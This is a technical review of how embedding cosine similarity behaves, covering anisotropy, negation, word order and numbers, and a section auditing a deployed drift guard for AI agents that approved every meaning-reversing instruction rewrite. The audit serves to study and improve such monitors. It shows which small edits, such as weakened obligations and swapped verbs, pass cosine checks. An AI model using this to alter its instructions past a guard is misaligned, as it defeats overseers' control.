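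The best threshold on the training examples was 0.8, which correctly classified 66% of the held-out test pairs. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts had labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% of pairs passed the threshold. The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses a word has, which tends to be higher for frequent words. The effect also appeared in a second dataset, which has human ratings from 1 to 10 and includes pairs of different words.

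Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When a word's vectors cover a larger region, more of them can fall outside the angle that the threshold allows, even if the meaning hasn't changed. The formal argument covers only two dimensions, and it doesn't explain why different occurrences of a frequent word have low cosines with each other. The researchers think the vectors of frequent words are probably less crowded, which would lower those cosines.

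A simple correction for frequency, adding it to a linear model with cosine, raised the explained variance in the human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest changing the training data or trying the kind of postprocessing that Timkey and van Schijndel used. Zhou and colleagues' experiments concern single words in BERT, so they don't establish how large the distortion is in a modern sentence encoder. If the distortion carries over, a single threshold will be stricter on text made of common words than on text full of rare ones.

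### What the remedies do to the vectors

Centering subtracts the average embedding of a collection from each embedding in it. In the derivation, this removes the shared part and leaves only the remainders, so the unrelated pair scores 0 and the paraphrase 0.6. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs and found that centering improved the match considerably in most models. It failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because centering changes a dimension's average but not its spread. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. After centering, the large dimension still accounts for 54% of the variance (900/1,667), so the cosine between two texts depends mostly on whether they fall on the same side of that dimension's average.

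The choice of collection matters too. If every text in it is about gun control, centering removes much of what the embeddings encode about gun control. Centering a group on its own average makes its homogeneity meaningless. The centered vectors then add up to zero, so the average dot product between pairs is slightly negative however similar the texts are. If the centered vectors have equal lengths, 100 texts always get a homogeneity of −1/99. The average therefore has to come from a separate reference collection, which must be the same for every group being compared.

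Standardization also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so the dimension in the example would account for 1/768 of the variance. This was the most successful remedy in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, improving agreement with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. But it treats each dimension separately, so it can miss a dominant direction that combines many of them.

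Another method centers the embeddings, then removes the few directions with the most variance, which need not align with individual dimensions. The usual rule is to remove one direction per hundred dimensions, or about seven for these models. Removing seven worked badly in RoBERTa's last layer, where removing only one gave better results. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of removals produced a significant improvement.

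Whitening keeps all the directions but rescales each one to the same variance and removes the correlations between them. No direction dominates afterwards, but directions that are mostly noise count as much as the rest. Whitening also needs a lot of text, because a 768-dimensional encoder has 295,296 separate variances and covariances to estimate.

Rank-based measures need no reference collection. They replace the numbers in each vector with their ranks and correlate the ranks. For example, the vectors (180, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and (180, −0.4, 0.6, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.99997 because the 180s are so much larger than the other numbers. Their ranks from smallest to largest are (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), which have a correlation of only 0.2. The large dimension still gets the top rank in both vectors, but with 768 dimensions this has little effect on the correlation.

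Contrastive training changes the encoder itself by pushing non-matching texts apart. It doesn't guarantee a low baseline. E5-large still has a baseline of 0.696, possibly because its loss uses a low temperature. A penalty on random pairs, like the one in EmbeddingGemma 2, targets the baseline directly.

### Does crowding do any harm?

Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other ways of scoring a pair of vectors, on all 19 encoders and seven datasets, by how well each one's ranking matched human labels. The gain over cosine depended on how much of the variance was in the largest dimension. On the ten encoders where that share was below 1%, the best alternative raised the average rank correlation by only 0.001, from 0.602 for cosine. On the nine encoders where it was above 1%, the best alternative raised the average by 0.055, from 0.324. The rank-based measure alone added 0.053 on those nine, so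 the gain didn't come only from picking the best alternative afterwards.

The baseline predicted the gain from switching measures less well than the variance in the largest dimension did. Across the 19 encoders, the gain had a correlation of 0.69 with the baseline and 0.95 with that variance. GPT-2 is an extreme case that inflates the second figure, but without it the correlation is still 0.91. E5-large has a higher baseline than BERT, yet no alternative usefully beat cosine on it, because no dimension dominates its variance. This fits the derivation, in which a shared part damages the ranking when it is uneven but not when it is constant.

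Parupudi also removed the ten leading directions from each encoder. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, which is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes anything else they encode. On the other ten encoders, removing the leading directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 because they contained useful information, so it is worth measuring the variance before removing them. Even after the removal, the crowded encoders remained far behind the well-spread ones, so anyone using a language model's raw vectors would usually do better to switch to a sentence encoder. The datasets consist of short, mostly English texts, so these results may not hold for long documents.

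Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, studied longer texts (this is Hang Gao, whereas Jun Gao led the 2019 work on vocabulary vectors). They argue that crowding does harm only when it comes from strong shifts of meaning within a text. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its k sentences, and D is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of sentences. Then the average cosine between the whole text and its sentences is

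√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences on one subject, with D = 0.1, the cosine similarity between each sentence and the average is about 0.95. For ten sentences on scattered subjects, with D = 0.5, it is about 0.74. Averaging therefore moves a varied text's embedding away from those of its own sentences, and it also moves the embeddings of different texts closer together. Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging sentence embeddings, but the pattern held in a test with BGE-large, where the diversity of the sentences had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their distance from the whole text.

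To separate the effect of length from that of content, Gao and colleagues lengthened each sentence in three ways: repeating it up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed, and joining it to random sentences. On abstracts of scientific papers, random joining raised the average cosine about three times as much as repetition did. They then searched the lengthened texts with 1,000 of the original sentences and compared the results with a search of the original collection. The top result almost always stayed the same with repetition, but with the other two methods it did so at most about 70% of the time, and less often as the texts grew longer.

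This shows convincingly that mixing subjects makes a sentence harder to find. It is weaker evidence that crowding is otherwise harmless, because repetition caused only mild crowding. The scoring also exaggerates the damage from mixing. When each text consists of a sentence and the ones that follow it, several texts contain the query word for word, but only the one that begins with it counts as the correct top result. Parupudi's result for E5-large is better evidence that a high baseline can be harmless, because it comes from comparing rankings with human labels.

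Both papers judge harm mainly by rankings, but a high baseline that doesn't harm rankings can still make a threshold unreliable. On the same scientific abstracts, Gao and colleagues measured an average cosine between sentences of 0.77 for E5-large, 0.21 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.14 for all-mpnet-base. The average also depends on the kind of text, though less than on the encoder. BGE-large averaged 0.50 on the abstracts and 0.36 on Wikipedia.

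Labelled examples can correct the scale. Parupudi fitted a curve that converts each measure's scores into estimates of the human label without changing how the pairs rank. On held-out pairs, this cut the differences in error between the 19 measures by a factor of about 20. A threshold set on the converted scores no longer depends on the encoder's raw scale, but fitting the curve requires enough labelled pairs like those the system will encounter.

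## Negation, word order and numbers

Encoders often give a high cosine to sentences that contradict each other, such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Anisotropy can't be the whole reason. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encoder all-mpnet-base gives unrelated sentences an average cosine of only 0.016, yet gives "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax". That is higher than the 0.78 it gives "Global warming is real" with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". On this encoder, any threshold that accepts the emphatic agreement also accepts the denial.

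### How often the denial wins

A 2025 test measured how often ten encoders gave a sentence a higher cosine with its paraphrase than with its negation. The first part used sentence pairs from a standard STS dataset that human raters had placed in the most similar group, plus a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. Guessing would score 50% on this part.

The second part used SemAntoNeg, a dataset that combines negation with antonyms. Each item offers three candidate paraphrases of a sentence. For example, the right choice for "The door is open" would be "The door is not closed", and the wrong ones would be "The door is not open" and "The door is closed". Guessing would score 33%. The table shows six of the ten encoders, and its second column gives each encoder's correlation with human similarity ratings.

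| Encoder | Correlation with human ratings | Paraphrase beats simple denial | SemAntoNeg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base | 86.4 | 71.5% | 31.3% |
| gte-base | 87.3 | 79.3% | 47.1% |
| bge-base | 86.8 | 75.1% | 53.7% |
| e5-large | 86.3 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| mxbai-embed-large | 88.6 | 83.6% | 65.8% |
| multilingual-e5 | 85.3 | 76.4% | 68.9% |

The STS correlations are all within about three points of each other, but the SemAntoNeg scores range from chance to more than twice chance. A good STS score is therefore no evidence that an encoder handles negation.

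Three larger encoders, built on language models from 2023 and 2024, had mixed results on SemAntoNeg. One based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 81.8%, but another of about that size, based on Mistral-7B, scored 58.5%, lower than several of the small encoders in the table. Newer encoders such as Harrier may do better, but their benchmark averages don't measure negation separately.

The simple test is also hard for a reason other than negation. The negated copy shares nearly every word with the original, while a paraphrase may share few, so an encoder that leans on lexical overlap will fail even if it registers the "not". (The audit of a drift guard in the next section holds word overlap fixed for this reason.)

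### Why one word changes so little

Suppose every word has its own vector of length 1, all these vectors are perpendicular, and a text's embedding is their average. Adding one new word to a text of n different words then gives a cosine with the original of

√(n/(n + 1))

The cosine similarity is 0.89 for a text of 4 words, 0.99 for 44 words and 0.999 for 500. It depends on how much text surrounds the new word, not on what the word means. Adding one "not" to a page of instructions would barely change it.

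*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta. A 44-word sentence from US federal regulations states that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negated version scored higher than the one that agreed with the original. The toy formula predicts that order, because the first change added two words and the second added one. This is a single example, and the negation is mild, because "may be available" already allows that the funding may not be.

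A real transformer could do better than the toy model, because "not" can change the vectors of all the words around it, but training does little to encourage this. Truong and colleagues trace the problem to learning meaning from context, since a sentence and its denial tend to occur in the same contexts, just as "hot" and "cold" do. The non-matches in contrastive training are rarely denials of the match, so the encoder can pick the right text by its subject alone. Training on search data may even move denials closer to the statements they deny, because the best match for "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" could be a passage explaining that it isn't. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues also consider the choice of non-matches critical for subtle distinctions, and they use language models to write harder ones.

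The amount of surrounding text also mattered in a larger test by Kersting and colleagues, where changes in meaning were easier to detect when the unchanged text was left out. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from the regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either lightly or so that its meaning changed. When they embedded both sentences together and used the cosine to the closest stored pair, the AUROC for detecting changed meanings was 0.919. When they embedded the sentences separately and compared the difference between the two vectors with the same difference for stored pairs, the AUROC was 0.973 with cosine and 0.986 with straight-line distance. The first sentence never changed, so if the search finds the original passage, the straight-line version amounts to comparing the second sentence with its original.

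Even 0.919 is a good score, but the harmless rewrites were deliberately minor. Looser paraphrases would have lower cosines and would be harder to distinguish from reversals.

### Word order and numbers

An encoder that counts words gives "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" a cosine of exactly 1, because they contain the same words. Jina AI, which builds encoders, found that its own jina-embeddings-v3 was hardly better, at 0.9884. An older Jina encoder gave "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse 0.9457. jina-embeddings-v3 still gave "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and the scrambled version "the Germany Berlin is capital of" a cosine of 0.9295.

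Embeddings can be insensitive to word order even without mean pooling. The encoder bge-base uses the vector of a special first token instead, and it gave the scrambled sentence a similarity of 0.9304. An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors averaged, but mean pooling doesn't necessarily discard word order, because a transformer's token vectors already depend on their positions. Jina AI concludes that language models learn sentence structure in their initial training and then lose some of it in contrastive training, but its blog post doesn't include a direct test of this. The largest BGE model, with ten times as many parameters as the smallest, was only slightly more sensitive to shuffling.

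Shuffling changed the embeddings of longer sentences somewhat more. With bge-base, the average cosine between a sentence and its shuffled version fell from 0.929 at three tokens to 0.877 at thirty, which is still well above many thresholds.

Changing a number replaces one word, so the toy model gives a cosine of (n − 1)/n for an n-word text. In a 20-word instruction, raising a payment limit from $100 to either $101 or $100,000 would give the same cosine, 0.95. A real encoder may distinguish the two changes, but there is much less evidence on numbers than on negation.

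Some of the evidence about numbers comes from SONAR's decoder, which turns an embedding back into text. Ten times, Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the embedding of a sentence about regulatory costs and decoded the result. All ten outputs kept the main estimate of $29 million, but none reproduced the range around it, $7.7 million to $87 million. The decoder instead returned "$77–$87 million", "$7.7 million to $8.7 million" and, once, "$7,700 to $8,700". Kersting and colleagues don't report what it returned without noise, so the errors could come from the encoder, the noise or the decoder. For limits, dates and doses, it would be safer to extract the numbers and compare them directly.

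### Missing or outweighed

When a sentence and its denial have a high cosine, the encoder may have lost the negation entirely. Alternatively, the embedding may represent the negation in a few small numbers, which affect the cosine much less than everything the two sentences share.

Suppose the third number in each of these embeddings records whether the horse is white:

| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with the first | Cosine after multiplying the third number by 5 |
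| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The horse is white | (10, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The horse is not white | (10, 0, −1) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| That stallion has a white coat | (9, 4, 1) | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The unweighted cosine ranks the denial above the paraphrase. Giving the third number more weight reverses the ranking without changing the encoder. If the third number were 0 in all three rows, weighting it differently would not change the ranking.

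The 2025 test tried this kind of reweighting on real encoders. The method estimates from labelled examples how much each dimension helps to separate paraphrases from denials, then gives the helpful dimensions larger weights. With weight wᵢ on dimension i, the similarity becomes

Σ wᵢ²uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ wᵢ²uᵢ² × √Σ wᵢ²vᵢ²)

On the simple denials, this raised the average score of the eight general-purpose encoders from 77.3% to 81.9%. It lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings only slightly, from 86.6 to 85.7. The same weights raised the SemAntoNeg score by only 2.4 points, so the improvement on "not" carried over poorly to antonyms and double negatives. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised that average much more, from 59.2% to 73.7%. Using 1,000 examples added only another 1.4 points.

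Reweighting can't add information to an embedding, so the improvement on held-out sentences is strong evidence that these embeddings already encoded a good deal about negation. The remaining errors may mean that the encoders lost the information, or that it lies in combinations of dimensions that weighting each dimension separately can't isolate. SemAntoNeg also has no human similarity ratings, so the test couldn't measure how much the larger improvement worsens similarity scores elsewhere. One can limit the damage by using the weighted similarity only where negation matters and keeping the plain cosine for sorting by topic.

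SONAR's decoder gives more direct evidence of what an embedding contains. From the embedding of a sentence about terrible food and slow service, it reproduced both complaints, changing only "at this restaurant" to "in this restaurant". At least in this hand-picked example, the embedding must have encoded that the food was terrible rather than excellent.

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable embeddings so that people can search for photographs with words. The queries "a dog" and "no dog" should rank photographs in opposite orders, but across many kinds of object, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. For "no X" queries, an image without X scored higher than an image with X only 11.2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

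The negation was nevertheless in the text embeddings. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" gave much the same direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Ranking images by that direction alone put an image without the object ahead 70% of the time. To see whether the score was drowning it out, Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding of a negated query into two parts:

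t = t_object + t_rest

The first part lies along the embedding of the plain query, and the second is perpendicular to it. Multiplying the second part by a growing factor raised the success rate for simple negation from 12% to about 66%. It didn't help with "neither A nor B", because there the second part favoured images that contained the objects.

Taking the negation out of the similarity score altogether worked best. Alshehri and colleagues estimated the probability p that an image contained the negated object and ranked the images by 1 − p, which was right 88.7% of the time. These experiments compare text with images, so they don't show how much negation affects the cosine between two texts. The reweighting results are better evidence for that.

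### Training on denials

Truong and colleagues tried to fix the problem through training. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four of the versions negated the sentence, one each with "not", a word such as "no" or "never", a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and an opposite. The other two hedged it with expressions such as "probably". They then trained all-mpnet-base contrastively, using the hedged versions as matches for the original and the negated ones as hard negatives. The aim was to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school", and "I will not go to school" far from it.

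After this training, the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine for the emphatic agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The retrained encoder also did better on NevIR, a search benchmark in which each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. An encoder gets credit for an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing would score 25%. The original all-mpnet-base scored 8.1%, and the retrained encoder scored 40.6%. An encoder that ignores negation would be expected to score well below chance, because it gives the two queries nearly the same embedding, prefers the same document for both and so gets one of them wrong. Two encoders that other teams had trained mostly on simple uses of "not" scored 14.6% and 18.1%, which suggests that the variety of negations in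 the training data matters.

Over 56 general tasks, the average score fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the search score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and clustering from 43.7 to 36.9. A rise in classification partly offset these losses in the average. This may be a good trade-off for a dedicated monitor, but it would be a poor one for an encoder that also has to find documents.

Treating hedged sentences as matches is also a drawback for safety work, because it trains the encoder to represent "the agent will ask for approval" and "the agent will probably ask for approval" as more alike, and a guard on instructions should detect that difference. Training on negation alone scored slightly higher across the four negation benchmarks (55.6 against 54.2) but worse on NevIR and general tasks.

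Training mainly fixes the distinctions that the data cover. Jina AI trained an older encoder on about 11,000 examples, 10,000 of which concerned negation. The cosine between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The cosine between a sentence about a journey from Paris to Tokyo and one about the reverse journey fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Such drops alone do not show that the encoder improved, because if the cosines of paraphrases fell by the same amount, it would be no better at ranking paraphrases above these pairs.

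Alshehri and colleagues are more pessimistic about retraining. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to handle negation or word order still scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on the "no X" test. These results may differ from Truong's because the test involves images. Two texts that deny the same thing can share a mark of negation in their embeddings, but photographs without a dog share no feature that marks its absence.

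### Reading both texts together

A model that reads two texts together can match a "not" in one with the claim it denies in the other before either is compressed. On NevIR, the language model Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% when Truong and colleagues showed it a query with both documents and asked which was more relevant, while their retrained encoder scored 40.6%. But Llama is dozens of times larger than the encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reading the texts together.

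In medicine, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of judging whether a model's answer agrees with a reference, contradicts it or does neither. Cosine similarity with the encoder GTE-large classified only 23.4% correctly, less than random guessing among three labels, and often rated sentences with opposite meanings as similar. A language model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task got 89.8% right. But a standard entailment model, which also processes both texts together, got only 27.0%, partly because it had to split long answers into pieces. Processing the texts together evidently isn't enough if the model isn't suited to their length and subject.

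A general-purpose LLM judge can miss negation too. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (2025) documents language models that handle a question correctly but miss the contradiction when the question is negated. Anyone replacing cosine similarity with such a judge should first test it on statements paired with their negations, using the kind of text it will monitor.

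## A deployed drift guard that caught none of 56 changed instructions

An AI agent may rewrite its instructions while it works, for example to shorten them or to hand part of a job to another agent. A drift guard should stop any rewrite that changes what the instructions require. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift guard used in production. The guard embeds the original instruction and the rewrite, computes drift as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and raises an alarm if the drift is above 0.4. It therefore accepts any rewrite whose cosine similarity with the original is at least 0.60.

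Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that broke the meaning and 15 that kept it, and it accepted all 71. The rewrites that broke the meaning had cosines between 0.832 and 0.9997, and those that kept it had cosines between 0.869 and 0.993. Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" in the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a cosine of 0.9608.

Raising the threshold would help little, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even when Frias used the test answers to choose the best threshold, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 and 0.550 on the two test sets, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

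If the 56 changed instructions are a fair sample of harmful rewrites, the guard's true catch rate could still be as high as about 5%. The gap between the lowest cosine, 0.832, and the threshold is stronger evidence that edits like these can't trigger the alarm. The guard might still catch an instruction replaced with text on another subject, but these test sets don't cover that case. Frias worked alone and audited only one deployed system from end to end, so the result doesn't show how common such guards are. *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, by Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, reports a similar problem in translation, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between a text and its translation even when the translation was poor.

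The table shows the AUROC for using cosine similarity to distinguish each kind of harmful rewrite from the faithful ones, with a lower cosine treated as more suspicious.

| Kind of change | AUROC, first test set | AUROC, separately written test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
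| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every rewrite that weakened an obligation had a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite. Cosine did only slightly worse than guessing on negation, the best-known weakness of encoders. The first set has 26 harmful rewrites and 5 faithful ones, and the second has 30 and 10. Each figure therefore comes from a few examples, and the order of the four kinds could easily change.

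Statements also become stronger or weaker when language models rewrite ordinary text, which *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies. Its control sets contain scientific sentences edited to be more or less certain, for example by changing "is" to "may". The median cosine between the original and edited sentences was close to 1.

### Why a reversal can look closer than a restatement

People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but most of the words to restate it faithfully. Frias measured lexical overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the "withhold" and "administer" sentences differ only in that word, they share 10 of 12 words, an index of 0.83. A faithful restatement such as "Do not give the trial medication to anyone whose chest feels tight" shares only "the" and "chest" with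 the original, or 2 of 21 words, an index of 0.10.

The word-averaging model from the previous section would give the reversal a cosine of 0.91 and the restatement 0.17. A trained encoder represents "drug" and "medication" as similar, so it would score the restatement closer to the reversal, but it may still score it lower. In Frias's corpus, overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

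Lexical overlap is therefore a confounder. It varies along with meaning, so a naive test can't separate their effects on the cosine. Frias compared ten reversals that kept most of the original's words with ten restatements that kept few, for each of two tasks. One task was judging whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other was judging whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Testing nine encoder configurations on both tasks gave 18 cells. The AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of them and at most 0.040 in the rest. Each cell contains 100 pairs of a reversal and a restatement, so the cosine ranked the restatement higher in at most four of the 100 pairs in any cell.

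An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, since reversing the guard's decisions would give a perfect score. But the reversed guard would raise an alarm whenever a rewrite kept the original's wording, so the result reflects the test set at least as much as the encoders.

The same confounder can also make an encoder look better than it is. If a test's harmless rewrites all change fewer words than its harmful ones, even a cosine that depended only on shared words would get a high AUROC. The choice of harmless examples can therefore make the same encoder look excellent or worse than chance.

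Real data need not be so extreme. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) sorts 505 answers about pharmaceutical process development by a judge's score and by whether their embedding similarity was above or below the median for their group of questions. Of the 77 answers that the judge marked as wrong, 22 were above the median. Of the 428 marked as right, 196 were below it. A check that rejected answers below the median would have a balanced accuracy of about 63%, so the cosine contains some information here, but the check would reject nearly half of the right answers. These wrong answers are also ordinary mistakes, most of which change more than one word.

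### The two-by-two test

To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each original text. Two reach the same decision as the original and two the opposite one, and within each of these pairs one variant has high lexical overlap with the original and the other has low overlap. Here is an example on the same plan, for the instruction "The agent must ask for approval before deleting files":

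| | High lexical overlap | Low lexical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same decision | The agent must get approval before deleting files | Never remove a document until a human signs off |
| Opposite decision | The agent need not ask for approval before deleting files | Feel free to remove documents without checking with anyone |

The naive test compares the top right cell with the bottom left one. The valid test compares the top and bottom cells within each column, where word overlap is about the same, and combines the two results. An encoder whose cosine depended only on shared words would get an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test.

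The corpus has ten originals for each of the two tasks, giving ten pairs per cell and 80 in total. With overlap held fixed, the AUROC for separating same-decision pairs from opposite-decision pairs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the 18 combinations of encoder and task. The median was 0.740 for hypotheses and 0.728 for constraints. The production guard's encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with embeddings shortened to 256 numbers, scored 0.535 for hypotheses and 0.440 for constraints. The full embeddings scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening didn't cause the low scores.

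The same corpus can also test how well the cosine detects overlap when the decision stays fixed. The AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for every encoder. Frias had made the difference in overlap between the high-overlap and low-overlap texts very large, so these values don't prove that cosines respond mainly to wording. With a much smaller difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

Some encoders clearly detected the reversals. The comparison closest to a guard's task set a complete reversal against a paraphrase with about the same high overlap. In that comparison, an encoder from the BGE family scored 0.900 on hypotheses and 0.790 on constraints, and another encoder, mxbai, scored 0.895 and 0.820. Eight of the 18 results were reliably above chance.

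Matching the overlap also overturned one of the paper's early findings. Without matching, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement did in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated this as a main result before recognizing that the difference in overlap caused it. With overlap matched, the texts with the opposite decision moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

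The figures for individual encoders are rough. With ten pairs per cell, the 95% interval for BGE's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and choosing the best two of nine configurations after seeing the results probably inflates their scores. One language model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, under one person's direction, and a single annotator supplied the labels. The released corpus has places for independent human labels, but they are still empty. The separate test set was written in an isolated session without access to the corpora or the code, but not by an independent human author. The contrast between the naive and matched results is much more reliable than any individual score, because the same encoders produced both.

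### What independent tests found

There appears to be no direct replication yet, but *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) reports a larger test on the same principle. The test used 900 pairs of English sentences from PAWS-X, a dataset in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases share nearly all their words, and matched word overlap between the two groups. Most of the 19 encoders had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best had 0.70, well below the 0.79 to 0.90 that Frias reports for the two strongest encoders.

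Part of the difference may be due to chance in the smaller sample, but the two tests also involve different changes. PAWS-X builds its difficult pairs by rearranging words, as in the reversed flight from Berlin to Amsterdam. Changing "withhold" to "administer" introduces a new word, which gives the encoder more information for distinguishing the two texts.

Results from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, fit this explanation. They tested two large embedding models, with about 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, on triplets of a statement, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the statement's words but has a different meaning. The models were nearly perfect on a dataset where the distractor mostly changes a named entity. On a second dataset, they did best when the main object of a description changed, and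 struggled when only an attribute such as colour, or a relation such as who did what to whom, changed. Embeddings can therefore place a paraphrase closer to the statement than a distractor that shares much of its wording. But a guard has to detect the kinds of change these models struggled with, and a larger encoder evidently doesn't remove the problem.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, provides the closest parallel to the guard's task. It contains 373 small edits to Quebec statutes in French, such as changing "must" to "may", multiplying an amount by ten or removing a negation. On average, the edited sentence had a Jaccard overlap of 0.93 with the original. Baral measured how far each edit moved a score along the range from an identical sentence to an unrelated one:

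margin = (score for identical − score for edited) / (score for identical − score for unrelated)

This accounts for an encoder's random-pair baseline, because the unrelated sentence sets the bottom of the scale. Cosine similarity from four sentence encoders gave margins of only 0.024 to 0.039. If identical sentences scored 1 and unrelated ones 0.3, a margin of 0.03 would put the edited sentence at about 0.98, so a threshold near the middle of the range would miss it.

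However, Baral did not include faithful paraphrases, and acknowledges this as a limitation. A small margin would be enough for detection if harmless edits changed the cosine even less. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses one possible control, inserting either "not" or the same number of harmless tokens at the same places in a sentence. This controls for the size of the edit but doesn't cover restatements in new words, which a guard also has to accept.

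Baral's results agree with Frias's in one respect. On average across 13 scoring methods, a removed negation was easier to detect (0.333) than an amount multiplied by ten (0.256) or a "must" changed to "may" (0.241). The hardest edit to detect was swapping "insurer" and "insured" (0.035).

### Default thresholds in agent software

Software for building agents often comes with a default similarity threshold. Frias found defaults of 0.8 for grading answers in LlamaIndex and 0.95 for removing redundant documents in LangChain, two widely used libraries. A keyword search found 36 places in public code that might check similarity against a threshold. Frias read 11 of them and confirmed that nine do, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. These examples show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

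Frias then applied five thresholds from shipped software and published advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to the two-by-two corpus. With nine encoder configurations and two tasks, this gave 90 results. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

These scores are low partly because the best threshold depends on how much wording the two texts share. The best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264. Using a single compromise threshold lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with using the best one for each group.

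With its default settings, LlamaIndex's grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's tests, depending on the encoder. Its balanced accuracy was 51% to 59%. In 20% to 90% of cases, LangChain's filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. The tests used short texts from Frias's own corpora, so the rates in real applications may be quite different.

The two libraries' documentation treats the risk differently. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* page still gives 0.8 as the default threshold, but warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is always correct, because the score mainly captures relevance. In one of its examples, "The sky is yellow" gets a cosine of 0.918 with the reference answer "The sky is blue". It passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass the default. In another, a refusal to answer that contains nothing about the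 sky scores 0.722 against a paragraph on why the sky is blue, only about 0.08 below the default threshold.

LangChain's reference page for *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* gives 0.95 as the default threshold for treating two documents as redundant, but includes no warning that documents above it may contradict each other. Frias also checked four software test suites and found no case where two texts shared wording but differed in the decision, so the developers' tests could not have exposed the problem.

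The same kind of threshold controls semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tested fixed thresholds on five streams of queries, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of queries that could receive a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.97 stayed within the limit in 9 of the 15 combinations of stream and limit, and 0.99 did so in 10. In the worst case at 0.99, the share of wrong answers was more than five times the limit.

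The effect of a strict threshold also varies widely with the traffic. At 0.97, the cache answered 66% of queries in a stream of chat prompts but only 0.3% in a mixed stream. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier findings that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect stored answers overlap heavily.

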